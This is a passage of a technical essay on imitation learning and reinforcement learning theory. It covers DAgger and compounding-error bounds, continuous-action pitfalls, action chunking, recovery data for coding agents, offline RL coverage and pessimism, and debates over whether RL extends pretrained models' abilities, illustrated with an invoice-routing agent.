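In the example with five lost steps, u is 5 and the bound is 0.5. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly uH rounds, DAgger has found a policy with a bound of this form plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all the rounds. It may be higher than the original ε because one policy now has to handle the states that follow mistakes as well as the normal ones. The proof also assumes a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) training loss, which neural networks don't have.

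*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so bad steering can end in a fall. A person supplied the steering to imitate. When an imitator trained only on the person's laps, adding more laps did little to reduce its falls, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 labeled images per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen.

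In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so an imitator pressed against one had no example of jumping from there and often stayed stuck. DAgger's learner also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert labeled those states "jump", and the learner eventually learned to free itself. It traveled slightly farther on average when the expert kept control for part of the time, with that share halving each round, than when the learner took full control after the first round (3,030 against 2,980, on stages about 4,250 long). Ross and colleagues suggest this is because the expert freed Mario when he was stuck, which made the collected data more varied.

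In handwriting recognition, accuracy rose only slightly, from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program used its guess at the previous letter to help identify the next one, but that guess had no effect on the next letter's image.

DAgger takes a lot of the expert's time. If a company runs 100 invoices per round for 20 rounds, and each invoice takes 50 steps, the clerks have 100,000 histories to label. At 30 seconds each, that is more than 800 hours. The clerks also have to say what they would do without doing it, which is awkward for a skill like steering. And someone has to let a half-trained agent make mistakes, which is fine in a video game but much less so with real payments or on a real road.

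### When the expert can't help

Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether a cleverer method could avoid the quadratic growth altogether. They considered tasks with S possible states and a deterministic expert, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. The learner gets n demonstrations and knows nothing else about how actions change the state. They proved that for any method there is some task on which the learner's expected extra cost is at least of the order of

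S H² / n.

Plain imitation already achieves this rate. The lower bound holds even if the learner can run n tasks itself and question the expert along the way, so in the worst case DAgger is no better than plain imitation.

The loss comes from states that the learner never visited while gathering data. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) describe the construction in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*. At each step, the learner has a chance of about S/n, a bound on the missing mass, of landing in a state where it has no record of the expert's action. It has to guess there, and in this construction it can't recover from a wrong guess. The chance that it has guessed wrong by step t is about St/n, and each step after a wrong guess adds 1 to the loss, so summing over the steps gives SH²/n.

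This agrees with the DAgger theorem. If nobody can recover from an error, u is about H, so the bound u × H × ε is again quadratic in H. An expert's advice helps a lot when the agent has skipped a supplier check, because the agent can still run the check, but it helps little once a payment has gone to a fraudster.

Knowing the exact probabilities of moving from one state to another helps the learner even in the worst case, because it can plan its own way back. A driver who has left the road can similarly steer toward it without having seen anyone do so. The 2021 paper shows that, with this knowledge, the best achievable growth in error is H^1.5, where H is the number of steps in the task. For a task of 100 steps, this reduces the factor from 10,000 to 1,000.

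### Why length sometimes doesn't matter

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, describe a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that seems to contradict this. If training minimizes the logarithmic loss, −log π(a | h), as language-model training does, task length may do no harm.

A simplified case shows how. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner has to choose among M candidate policies, one of which is the expert's own. For each candidate, let q be the share of tasks in which it would depart from the expert at least once. It then agrees with n independent demonstrations from start to finish with probability (1 − q)^n, which is at most e^(−nq). Allowing for all M candidates, we can be 95% confident that every candidate that fits all the demonstrations has

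q ≤ ln(20M) / n.

The bound on q does not depend on the task length H. With a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, q is at most 0.17%, whether a task takes ten steps or a thousand. Minimizing the logarithmic loss finds such a candidate because the loss is infinite for any policy that rules out a recorded action. More generally, the losses for each step add up to the loss for the whole demonstration, so training on individual steps amounts to fitting whole tasks.

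If the total loss on a task is at most 1, as when an invoice ends up on either the right desk or the wrong one, the expected extra loss is at most q. If every step can add a loss of 1, the expected extra loss is at most qH, which grows linearly, not quadratically, with the task's length.

Ross and Bagnell's bound remains correct, but it holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. When the same rule applies at every step, a longer demonstration provides more labeled examples of that rule, so the error rate per step tends to fall. It doesn't fall in Rajaraman and colleagues' worst case, because the right action in a state can differ at every step, and the extra steps of a longer demonstration give no information about the right actions at earlier steps. With S states, A possible actions and H steps, the number of candidate policies M is A^(SH), so ln M is SH ln A. Putting this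 into the bound that depends on ln M and multiplying by H gives S H² ln A / n, which matches their quadratic rate except for the factor ln A.

How encouraging this is for language-model agents depends on two conditions. First, the number of candidate policies must be modest compared with the number of demonstrations. A network with a billion 16-bit weights can represent so many policies that the bound would give no guarantee until the company had collected more than eleven billion demonstrations. Networks learn from far fewer, so counting policies this way is a poor guide to how much data they need.

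The second condition, that one of the candidates matches the expert, is more troubling because a small model that imitates a much larger one may be unable to represent what the larger one does. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that quality in this case again degrades with length, even under the logarithmic loss. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) shows that whether this happens depends partly on how one measures error. Under the measure that corresponds to the training loss, a model's inability to match the expert increases error by only a constant factor at any length, but the error from having too little data can grow in proportion to length.

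The drift that Lauffer and colleagues measured fits this. Their imitators were trained with the logarithmic loss to copy a stronger model from a few thousand demonstrations.

### Steering, gripping and other continuous actions

The argument about candidates relies on exact matches. An agent can match "route to Procurement" exactly, but if a driver turns the wheel by 3.217 degrees, an imitator might turn it by 3.219. Such an imitator departs from the expert at the first step of every task, so q is 1 and the bound is useless. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple case in which a learner can predict the expert's action to within 1/n after n examples and still have zero chance of matching it exactly. For continuous actions, we therefore need to know what happens after a small deviation.

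They illustrate the difficulty with a system that has a single number as its state. Let x_t be the distance from the expert's path and u_t the learner's correction, with

x_{t+1} = ξ × 1.05 × x_t + u_t,

where ξ is either +1 or −1 and the learner doesn't know which. (The 1.05 is an illustrative value.) The expert never leaves the path, so the demonstrations show x = 0 throughout and reveal nothing about ξ. Near the path, any smooth rule looks like u = kx for some number k. Each step then multiplies the deviation by k + 1.05 or by k − 1.05, and whatever k is, one of these has a size of at least 1.05. If the learner is unlucky, a deviation of 0.001 becomes at least 0.13 after 100 steps and 17 after 200.

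This system runs away without control, but the main theorem concerns systems that settle down both on their own and under the expert's control. Simchowitz and colleagues construct two such systems whose demonstrations look the same, but where copying the expert of one destabilizes the other. They prove that if the imitator's policy is smooth, uses only the current state, and has at most a fixed amount of random noise, its error in use can exceed the best achievable error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows as 1.05^H, up to a ceiling. The theorem covers every way of learning from the demonstrations, including methods that are given the rewards, as long as the learner can't practice and doesn't know the dynamics. If the uncontrolled system may be unstable and has enough dimensions, the factor is 2^H and the result applies to every kind of policy.

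In the simulation of the stable case, the imitator's error when controlling the system rose during training, while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. An engineer who looked only at the held-out error would therefore have kept training. Random control inputs outperformed all of the learned policies.

| Source | Main assumptions | Possible growth of extra cost with H |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Fixed error rate ε in the expert's states; errors may be permanent | εH² |
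| Ross and colleagues | Expert labels the learner's states; one error costs at most u | uεH |
| Rajaraman and colleagues | S states, n demonstrations, unknown dynamics; the right action can change at every step; errors may be permanent | SH²/n, even with queries |
| Foster and colleagues | Learner can represent the expert; number of candidates and total cost don't grow with H | None |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, smooth imitator, stable but unknown dynamics | 1.05^H, up to a ceiling |
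| Simchowitz and colleagues | Continuous actions, possibly unstable dynamics, any imitator | 2^H, up to a ceiling |

The lower bounds show that bad cases exist, but they don't predict how a typical robot will behave. For instance, if an action directly sets the position of a robot's arm, the arm goes roughly where the policy sends it, and earlier deviations don't multiply. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that the growth is then closer to H².

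Many robot policies round each movement to one of a limited set of values, so that a network can choose among them as it would among words. This makes exact matches with the demonstrations possible again, but it introduces a rounding error that could also grow exponentially. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) prove that the effect of this error grows only polynomially if the dynamics are stable and the policy's probabilities change smoothly enough from state to state. They also suggest adding a learned model of the dynamics, which gives a better bound without requiring this smoothness.

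### Disturbing the expert

In the example with the unknown sign ξ, the demonstrations don't reveal the sign because the expert is good enough to stay on the path. Suppose engineers push the system off the path by 0.1 while the expert is at the controls. The expert corrects by −0.105 if ξ is +1 and by +0.105 if ξ is −1. The learner can work out which rule to follow from a single correction. Engineers call this noise injection. Unlike DAgger, it doesn't require a half-trained policy to take control, and the expert supplies labels by acting normally.

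Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain imitation avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's control is stabilizing and the expert's states are spread smoothly enough around the usual path. Small random disturbances can produce this spread when the controls can push the system in every direction. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also adopts this remedy, on the grounds that no change to the learning procedure alone can prevent the exponential growth.

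Noise only covers states near the expert's path, though. Randomly nudging the steering wheel during demonstrations will show how to return from the edge of a lane, but is unlikely to show what to do after a wrong turn into a parking garage. For an invoice agent, it isn't clear what a small nudge would be.

### Predicting several actions at once

Action chunking, the other remedy in that title, is standard in robotics. The policy observes once, predicts the next several actions, and carries out some or all of them before observing again. Lazzati and colleagues tested it on Libero, a set of simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Chunking raised the success rate from 68.9% to 89.2% on a group of 90 tasks, and from 19.8% to 88.7% on a group of ten.

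The usual explanation is that a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to go wrong. Lazzati and colleagues tested this with a delayed policy, which decides at every step but uses an observation from several steps earlier. It has as many chances to go wrong as an ordinary policy, yet it reached 94.0% on the 90 tasks and 86.8% on the ten.

Older observations can help because the robot had drifted less when it made them, so they look more like the demonstrations. Assuming smooth, deterministic dynamics, the worst-case growth in error over H steps falls from 2^H to (k + 1)^(H/k), whether the robot uses a delay or a chunk of k steps. With H = 100 and k = 10, it falls from about 10^30 to about 10^10, which is still too large to be reassuring.

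The demonstrators' pauses also contributed. In one task, people opening a drawer paused briefly with the gripper on the handle, at around step 80. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so the current observation alone doesn't show whether it is time to pull. A policy that uses only that observation learns to move with some probability, and may move too soon. An observation from before the pause provides the missing information. This resembles the clerk's unrecorded phone call, except that here the missing fact is in the robot's own recent past.

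Delay explained only part of the chunked policy's advantage. On a difficult tool-hanging task from another benchmark, the ordinary policy succeeded 28.0% of the time, the delayed one 51.6% and the chunked one 75.2%. When the researchers picked a random delay for the chunked policy at each step, it succeeded 71.8% of the time. They conclude that chunking helps partly because the policy learns to predict each action from many different moments, and the errors in those predictions partly cancel.

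Chunking makes the robot less likely to reach an unfamiliar state, but it adds no examples of what to do there. The robot also acts without new observations during each chunk, so if it drops a cup, it may carry on with its plan until the chunk ends.

### Recovery data for language-model agents

Lauffer and colleagues adapted DAgger to programming agents. The student model starts trying to fix a bug, and after a random number of turns, up to 30, the expert takes over and finishes the task. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the faulty code, and the expert then found it, wrote a patch and tested it. They kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the student only on the expert's part. In standard DAgger, the expert labels single steps, so there would be no finished program to test.

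On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a student model with 32 billion weights solved 31.2% before the additional training. Training on 3,000 complete expert runs raised this to 36.0%, while training on a mixture of 961 complete runs and 961 takeovers raised it to 39.0% with fewer runs in total. Adding more complete runs to the mixture brought the score to 40.0%. In early experiments, the mixture did better than either kind of data alone, which makes sense, because the agent still has to know how to do the job when nothing has gone wrong.

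Recovery data has to include the student's mistakes as context without teaching the student to make them. When the researchers also trained the 32-billion-weight student on its own turns before the takeover, its score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, which wiped out nearly all of the gain. When they instead left in runs where the agent had repeated the same action or kept rereading files, the score fell to 36.4%, even though all those runs had ended in working code.

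It is unclear how much the students learned about recovery. Lauffer and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the failed runs. After training on complete expert runs alone, 17.6% of failures ended without a submitted patch, and half of these were stuck in a loop. After training on the best mixture, 18.1% ended without a patch, and 54% of these were stuck in a loop. The student trained on the mixture solved more bugs but was apparently no better at getting out of loops, the failure one would most expect recovery data to fix.

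*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes teacher and student actions within the same run, much as the original algorithm does with β. With models of 4 and 8 billion weights, this beat ordinary fine-tuning, on-policy distillation (in which the student does all the acting), and a common form of reinforcement learning. The result fits the Mario experiment, since a weak student acting alone can spend most of a run stuck in the same place.

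All these students were much weaker than their teachers. A company that trains the strongest available model has no stronger one to take over when that model goes wrong. Lauffer and colleagues suggest that the expert could instead be a person, a model with more computing time, or a model given hints that the student won't have. The planning program that taught a student to play Mario had such a hint, because it could read the game's internal state. But hints can bring back the phone call problem, because the student can't see what the expert based its choice on.

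## What can records teach about actions nobody took?

An agent that imitates the company's clerks can at best match them. If most clerks kept using the $50,000 threshold after October, the agent learns to do the same. But the company's logs may also contain outcomes, such as late payments and audit findings, and these could show that the few clerks who chose Procurement did better. Offline reinforcement learning uses these outcomes by learning a policy from logged actions and rewards. The agent doesn't act until training has finished.

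Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that learning from records suits work with patients, customers or students. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient, and a learner that experimented on real patients could do serious harm before it had learned much. But each log entry gives the result of only one action, so the learner has to compare what different clerks did in similar situations. This works only if some clerk tried the better action.

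### The coverage ratio

Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that a good policy spends in state s taking action a, and let μ(s, a) be the share of log entries with that state and action. The coverage ratio, or concentrability coefficient, is the largest value of one divided by the other:

C = max_{s,a} d(s, a) / μ(s, a).

Suppose sending large consulting invoices to Procurement makes up 20% of a good policy's decisions but only 0.1% of those in the logs. The ratio for that state and action is 0.2 / 0.001 = 200, so C is at least 200. If no clerk ever sent one there, the ratio is infinite.

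Jiang and Xie show how C enters the error bounds. Suppose the learner has n records and a finite set F of candidate value functions. Under some further assumptions, its error in estimating how well a policy would do is at most of the order of

V_max / (1 − γ) × √(C ln(|F|/δ) / n),

where δ is the chance that the bound fails, and V_max and γ are again the maximum total reward and the discount. A ratio of 200 therefore calls for 200 times as many records as a ratio of 1 to get the same guarantee. If C is infinite, the guarantee disappears. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that no algorithm can then promise to do better than the policy that produced the logs.

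Even when the ratio is infinite, the learner may be able to generalize from other cases. Suppose nobody has sent a $45,000 invoice to Procurement, but clerks have sent many for $30,000 and $60,000. If the value of sending an invoice there changes in a straight line with the amount, those cases also determine the value at $45,000. Jiang and Xie give a version of the ratio for this situation that stays finite as long as the logs include every relevant combination of features. This is coverage by rule, and its estimates can be wrong if the value doesn't change in a straight line.

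One popular way of judging a new policy is to give more weight to recorded tasks that the policy would have been likely to produce. This works poorly for long tasks. If clerks choose at random between two options at each of 50 steps, only about one recorded task in 10^15 will match a given policy at every step. Methods that use states avoid this problem because they can combine steps from different clerks' tasks whenever those tasks pass through the same state. This helps less with a language-model agent, since its histories rarely repeat.

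### Why a learner overrates untried actions

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that estimating each action's value from logs and picking the highest can fail even when the logs consist mostly of the best action. In the paper's example, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the logs contain ten of these worse actions, each tried once, the chance that at least one of them gave a reward of 1 is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. When that happens, the learner picks an action with an estimated reward of 1 and a true average of 0.25.

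The error spreads when a task has several steps. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward that the learner expects after taking action a in state s. A standard method, Q-learning, moves Q(s, a) toward

r + γ max_{a'} Q(s', a'),

where r is the logged reward and s' the next state. The maximum runs over every action available in s', including those that no clerk tried there. The network has to guess their values, and some guesses will be too high. The maximum tends to select those, and the update then passes the inflated value back to the step before.

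Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, tested learning from recorded actions on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents used the same algorithm and trained at the same time on the same data, but only one controlled the robot. The other agent did much worse in every trial. In a second experiment, the learner received a million steps from a trained expert. It soon began to prefer actions that the expert never took, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed to learn the task. A third experiment added a lot of random variation to the recorded actions to widen coverage, but the learner's value estimates were still unstable and it performed poorly.

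When the agent in control overrated an action, it tried the action, got a poor result and lowered its estimate. The watching agent kept its mistakes because it got no new data to correct them. Acting tends to produce data exactly where the agent is too optimistic, which is a precise form of Sutton's premise about checking knowledge against experience.

The problem appeared in Atari games as well as in Hopper. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the algorithms of the time generally played worse than the policy that had produced the records they were trained on.

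### Pessimism and its price

Fujimoto and colleagues' answer was to keep the agent close to its data. A second network learns which actions are likely in each state according to the logs and proposes a few, and the agent picks the one with the highest estimated value. Rashidinejad and colleagues analyze a more general approach, which subtracts a penalty from each estimate and makes the penalty larger for actions with fewer records. With rewards between 0 and 1, A possible actions and N(a) records of action a, the penalty is

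b(a) = √(ln(2A/δ) / (2N(a))).

The learner chooses the action with the highest average reward minus penalty. This is a lower confidence bound, so the true value is unlikely to be below it. The table applies the method to a single kind of invoice with four possible actions and δ = 0.05. (An action with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.)

| Action | Records | Average reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
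|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts manager | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Procurement | 100 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Legal department | 1 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.59 |
| Back to the supplier | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A naive learner would choose the legal department because of one lucky invoice, while a pessimistic learner would choose Procurement. But if the clerks had sent only ten invoices to Procurement, its penalty would be 0.50 and its lower bound 0.30. The pessimistic learner would then stay with the accounts manager and miss the better choice.

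Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that in single-state problems like this one, the method's expected loss is at most on the order of √(C/N), up to a logarithmic factor, where N is the total number of records and C compares the logs with the best policy alone. Much of the earlier theory required logs that covered every policy well, including terrible ones, and few real logs could do that. If the best action makes up more than half of the logs, copying the most common action does even better, and its error shrinks exponentially as records accumulate. Copying fails completely when most clerks are wrong, as they might have been in the weeks after October.

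For larger problems, *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds the penalty into training, lowering a network's value estimates so that its estimate for a policy is a lower bound on the policy's true value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, warns that this tends to make the estimates too low. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) separates error caused by lucky records, which a suitable penalty can remove, from error caused by missing information, which pessimism can't reduce. Pessimism keeps the agent from gambling on the supplier option but can't show whether that option would have worked out.

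### When good coverage is not enough

Even logs that cover every policy well may not be enough. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) constructed problems with two actions in which the coverage ratio is at most 16 for any policy. The learner chooses between two candidate value functions, and the correct one for any policy is among them. Even so, the number of records any method needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. With 10^18 states, that is about a million records, up to a constant factor.

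The logs in this construction include states that no policy can reach, a problem Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. These states create misleading correlations with the reachable ones, and when there are very many states, the learner can't tell from the records where each action leads. A second theorem shows that removing the unreachable states doesn't fully solve the problem. Even if real policies produced all the logs, the number of records needed can still grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage ratio or the length of the task.

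Methods with good guarantees get around this by assuming more about the candidate value functions. The assumption is that using any candidate in the update rule above to revise the estimates for the previous step always produces another candidate in the set. Jiang and Xie note that without this assumption, a standard method can diverge even with unlimited data and a single adjustable weight. Adding candidates can break the assumption, so a larger network isn't automatically safer.

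According to Foster and colleagues, the difficulty goes away if the learner can start from the situations in the data and try things out, even with the same coverage and the same candidates. In their example, a learner that cannot experiment this way improves only very slowly with more records of the same kind.

### Answers a language model already gives sometimes

A language model in a training environment can experiment, but it gets a score only for answers that it actually produces. Before training, its own samples play much the same role as the clerks' logs. If it gives the right answer once in a million samples, 1,000 samples will include that answer with a probability of

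1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1000 ≈ 0.1%.

The other 99.9% of the time, every sample fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) analyse this case in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* for GRPO, a widely used training method that compares each sample's score with the average for the same question. If every score is zero, the average is also zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the change in the weights. The model therefore learns nothing from the hardest questions, where it has the most to learn.

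Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, studied how pretraining determines which answers are within reach. Let π(y | x) be the probability of answer y to question x in the data, and π̂(y | x) the probability that the trained model gives it. Their measure, the coverage profile, is

Cov_N = P[π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N],

with y drawn from the data. This is the share of answers that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower is better. It resembles the coverage ratio but counts how many answers exceed a limit, where the ratio takes only the worst one. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces about N answers and a scorer picks the best. They think reinforcement learning needs something similar, though that is less well understood.

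The usual training loss can be a poor guide to coverage because it is an average. Suppose one model makes every answer 100 times too rare, while another is almost exactly right on 99% of answers but makes the other 1% e^100 times too rare. The second model's loss is only 0.01 × 100 = 1 above the minimum, compared with ln 100 ≈ 4.6 for the first. But with N = 1,000, the first model covers every answer, while the second will almost never produce the last 1%. In an experiment on graph problems, the loss kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse.

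Their main result, which is more encouraging, is that next-token prediction improves coverage as a side effect and can do so without the penalty for long answers that affects the loss. The proof assumes that some network of the chosen kind can match the data and that the data contains good answers. That fits Patel's view of human text as a useful starting point.

### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the pretrained model?

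If reward can strengthen only what a model already produces, reinforcement learning may only make existing abilities more reliable. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each problem in 80% of a benchmark, and no chance on the rest. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 4% to 54%, but its pass@128 falls from almost 80% to 60%.

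Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their pretrained versions when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more frequent and loses some rare ones. Imitating a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

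One objection is that pretrained models may be guessing. Answers on AIME, a mathematics competition Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found the trained model ahead at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had checked some reasoning by hand, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems that the pretrained model solved less than 5% of the time. The guessing objection may weaken their AIME results, but it hardly affects their programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

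Another reply is that the training was too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats the complaint that many runs stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to find anything new. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) says that ProRL, a project that trained for much longer, reported solving some problems that the starting model had failed despite extensive sampling. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes eight successive runs that raised the logic-puzzle scores of a model with 1.5 billion weights by 54.8%, but those are single-attempt scores, which don't bear on the dispute. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found long stretches with almost no reward followed by sudden success, which a short run would have missed. As evidence against this reply, *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues,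 2025) compared models before and after training and found that more questions lost a correct answer than gained one.

Results from 2026 suggest that both patterns are real. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) usually saw pass@1024 fall, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the pretrained model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They also show that such a rise can happen without any new strategy. If training increases a strategy's frequency from one sample in 10,000 to one in 100, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,024 samples rises from about 10% to almost 100%.

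"Beyond the pretrained model" therefore has no precise meaning. A language model gives nearly every possible answer at least a tiny probability, so the practical test is whether the answer turns up in a practical number of attempts. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 went beyond what people had written, but they don't settle the matter either, because they don't show how often the pretrained models would have found them.

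*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training by reward helped a tool-using agent answer questions that require two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts, the agent trained by reward solved 81 of 100 questions and the original agent solved 77. Training added five questions and lost one, but if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence for an advantage over imitation is stronger. An agent trained on expert demonstrations for the same 200 training questions solved only 73. The agent trained by reward solved nine questions that this agent missed, and missed one that it solved.

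### Building an answer from pieces

The one-in-a-million calculation assumes that the model must stumble on the whole answer at once. Suppose the answer takes six steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it succeeds once in a million attempts. If easier problems reward the steps separately and training raises each to 90%, the chance of getting all six right is 0.9^6, or 53%. The pretrained model therefore has to get each step right some of the time, even if it almost never gets the whole answer right.

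Abdulsalam and colleagues saw something similar in a small network. They pretrained it to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the length limit. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the pretrained network solved none in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on easier levels, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to merge rules. For example, it combined the rules that turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", and began to turn "bae" directly into "a". A network trained to imitate its own successful attempts improved faster at first but then stalled, because it also copied any invalid steps they contained.

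Models don't always combine their skills so well. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained to reach a target number by arithmetic could reuse parts of their solutions in larger problems, but still did poorly on certain lopsided expressions. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning produced strong gains on separate mathematical skills but none on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most of the paper's tests that required a new strategy.

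A few demonstrations can sometimes supply the missing step. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems. Across five models, this raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

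Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much a model must learn in pretraining for reinforcement learning to improve it further. They pretrained networks on artificial arithmetic problems of up to ten operations. Reinforcement learning extended what the networks could solve if it used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the networks could already solve occasionally. In a separate experiment, they varied how often pretraining included problems set in a second, unfamiliar context. When these made up 0.1% of the data or less, later reinforcement learning in that context failed. At 1%, it worked even on problems of 20 operations, although the pretraining examples from that context had only two. The networks had 100 million weights and were trained only on arithmetic, so the 1% threshold is unlikely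 to carry over to a large model or to work in an accounts department.

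## Does training in many environments prepare an agent for a new one?

A network that already knows the pieces can learn to combine them in longer problems of the same kind. An invoice agent must also adapt to a new company. Its developers train it in mock companies, and then a customer uses it in a real one with different software and rules. Nobody can build a mock copy of every customer in advance, so the developers have to hope that practice in enough companies prepares the agent for the next one.

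### A bet on thousands of environments

Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, expects agents trained across thousands of varied environments to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) concede that agents trained in a few narrow environments generalize poorly. They compare today's reinforcement learning with language modeling before 2020, when researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each task. GPT-3 was instead trained on a very broad collection of text, and it often beat the specialized models after seeing a few examples in its input.

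They also estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of nonstop work at five minutes each. Bringing reinforcement learning up to the scale of pretraining would take a thousand times as much computation and roughly 6,000 years' worth of tasks, and they settle on 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude. They suggest getting these tasks by having models rebuild existing software from a detailed specification, since a program can check automatically whether the copy behaves like the original. They admit that such tasks are somewhat artificial, and they doubt that an agent trained this way would be much good at management.

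Patel took nearly the opposite view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her recent work had involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and would be easy to train for. Patel thinks this misses what makes human workers valuable. The biologist's lab prepares slides in its own way, so somebody would have to build a training pipeline for that lab, and another for her next small task. He says people do a hundred things a day that need judgment and context they picked up at work, and these tasks differ from person to person and from day to day.

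He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, there is little point in training them on every piece of software beforehand, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not close.

One reply, which Patel considers himself, is that it is cheaper to build a shared skill in once than to have every copy learn it at every company. Suppose advance training in a skill costs F, and learning it on the job costs c at each of N workplaces. Advance training is then cheaper if

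F < N × c.

N is in the millions for using a web browser, so almost any F is worth paying, but it is 1 for reading one lab's slides. Patel accepts the reply for browsers and terminals but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is like reading the slides. I think the reply also weakens his dilemma. An AI company could sensibly pay for browser training even if it expected its models to learn on the job a year later, so its spending on environments is weak evidence about what it expects.

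The two sides also want different things from advance training. Patel asks whether the agent will already have the skill when it arrives, while Barnett and colleagues want it to learn the skill quickly once it is there. For example, an agent that has never seen this lab's slides might have learned in other labs to ask for twenty labeled examples before it starts.

### What makes an environment new?

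People use "more environments" loosely, and some of the disagreement comes from that. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, separate three things that developers can add to training:

- **Attempts** are further runs at the same task, such as another try at the $45,000 invoice.
- **Tasks** change the goal, the constraints or the starting conditions. An example is a different invoice at the same mock company.
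- **Environments** change the rules of interaction: which actions exist, what they do, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A second mock company with different accounting software would qualify.

An environment counts as new only if the agent could tell the difference by acting in it. Rewriting the accounting software's hidden code doesn't create a new environment if every command still gets the same response. Zhang and colleagues argue that only the third kind of addition trains an agent to cope with unfamiliar rules.

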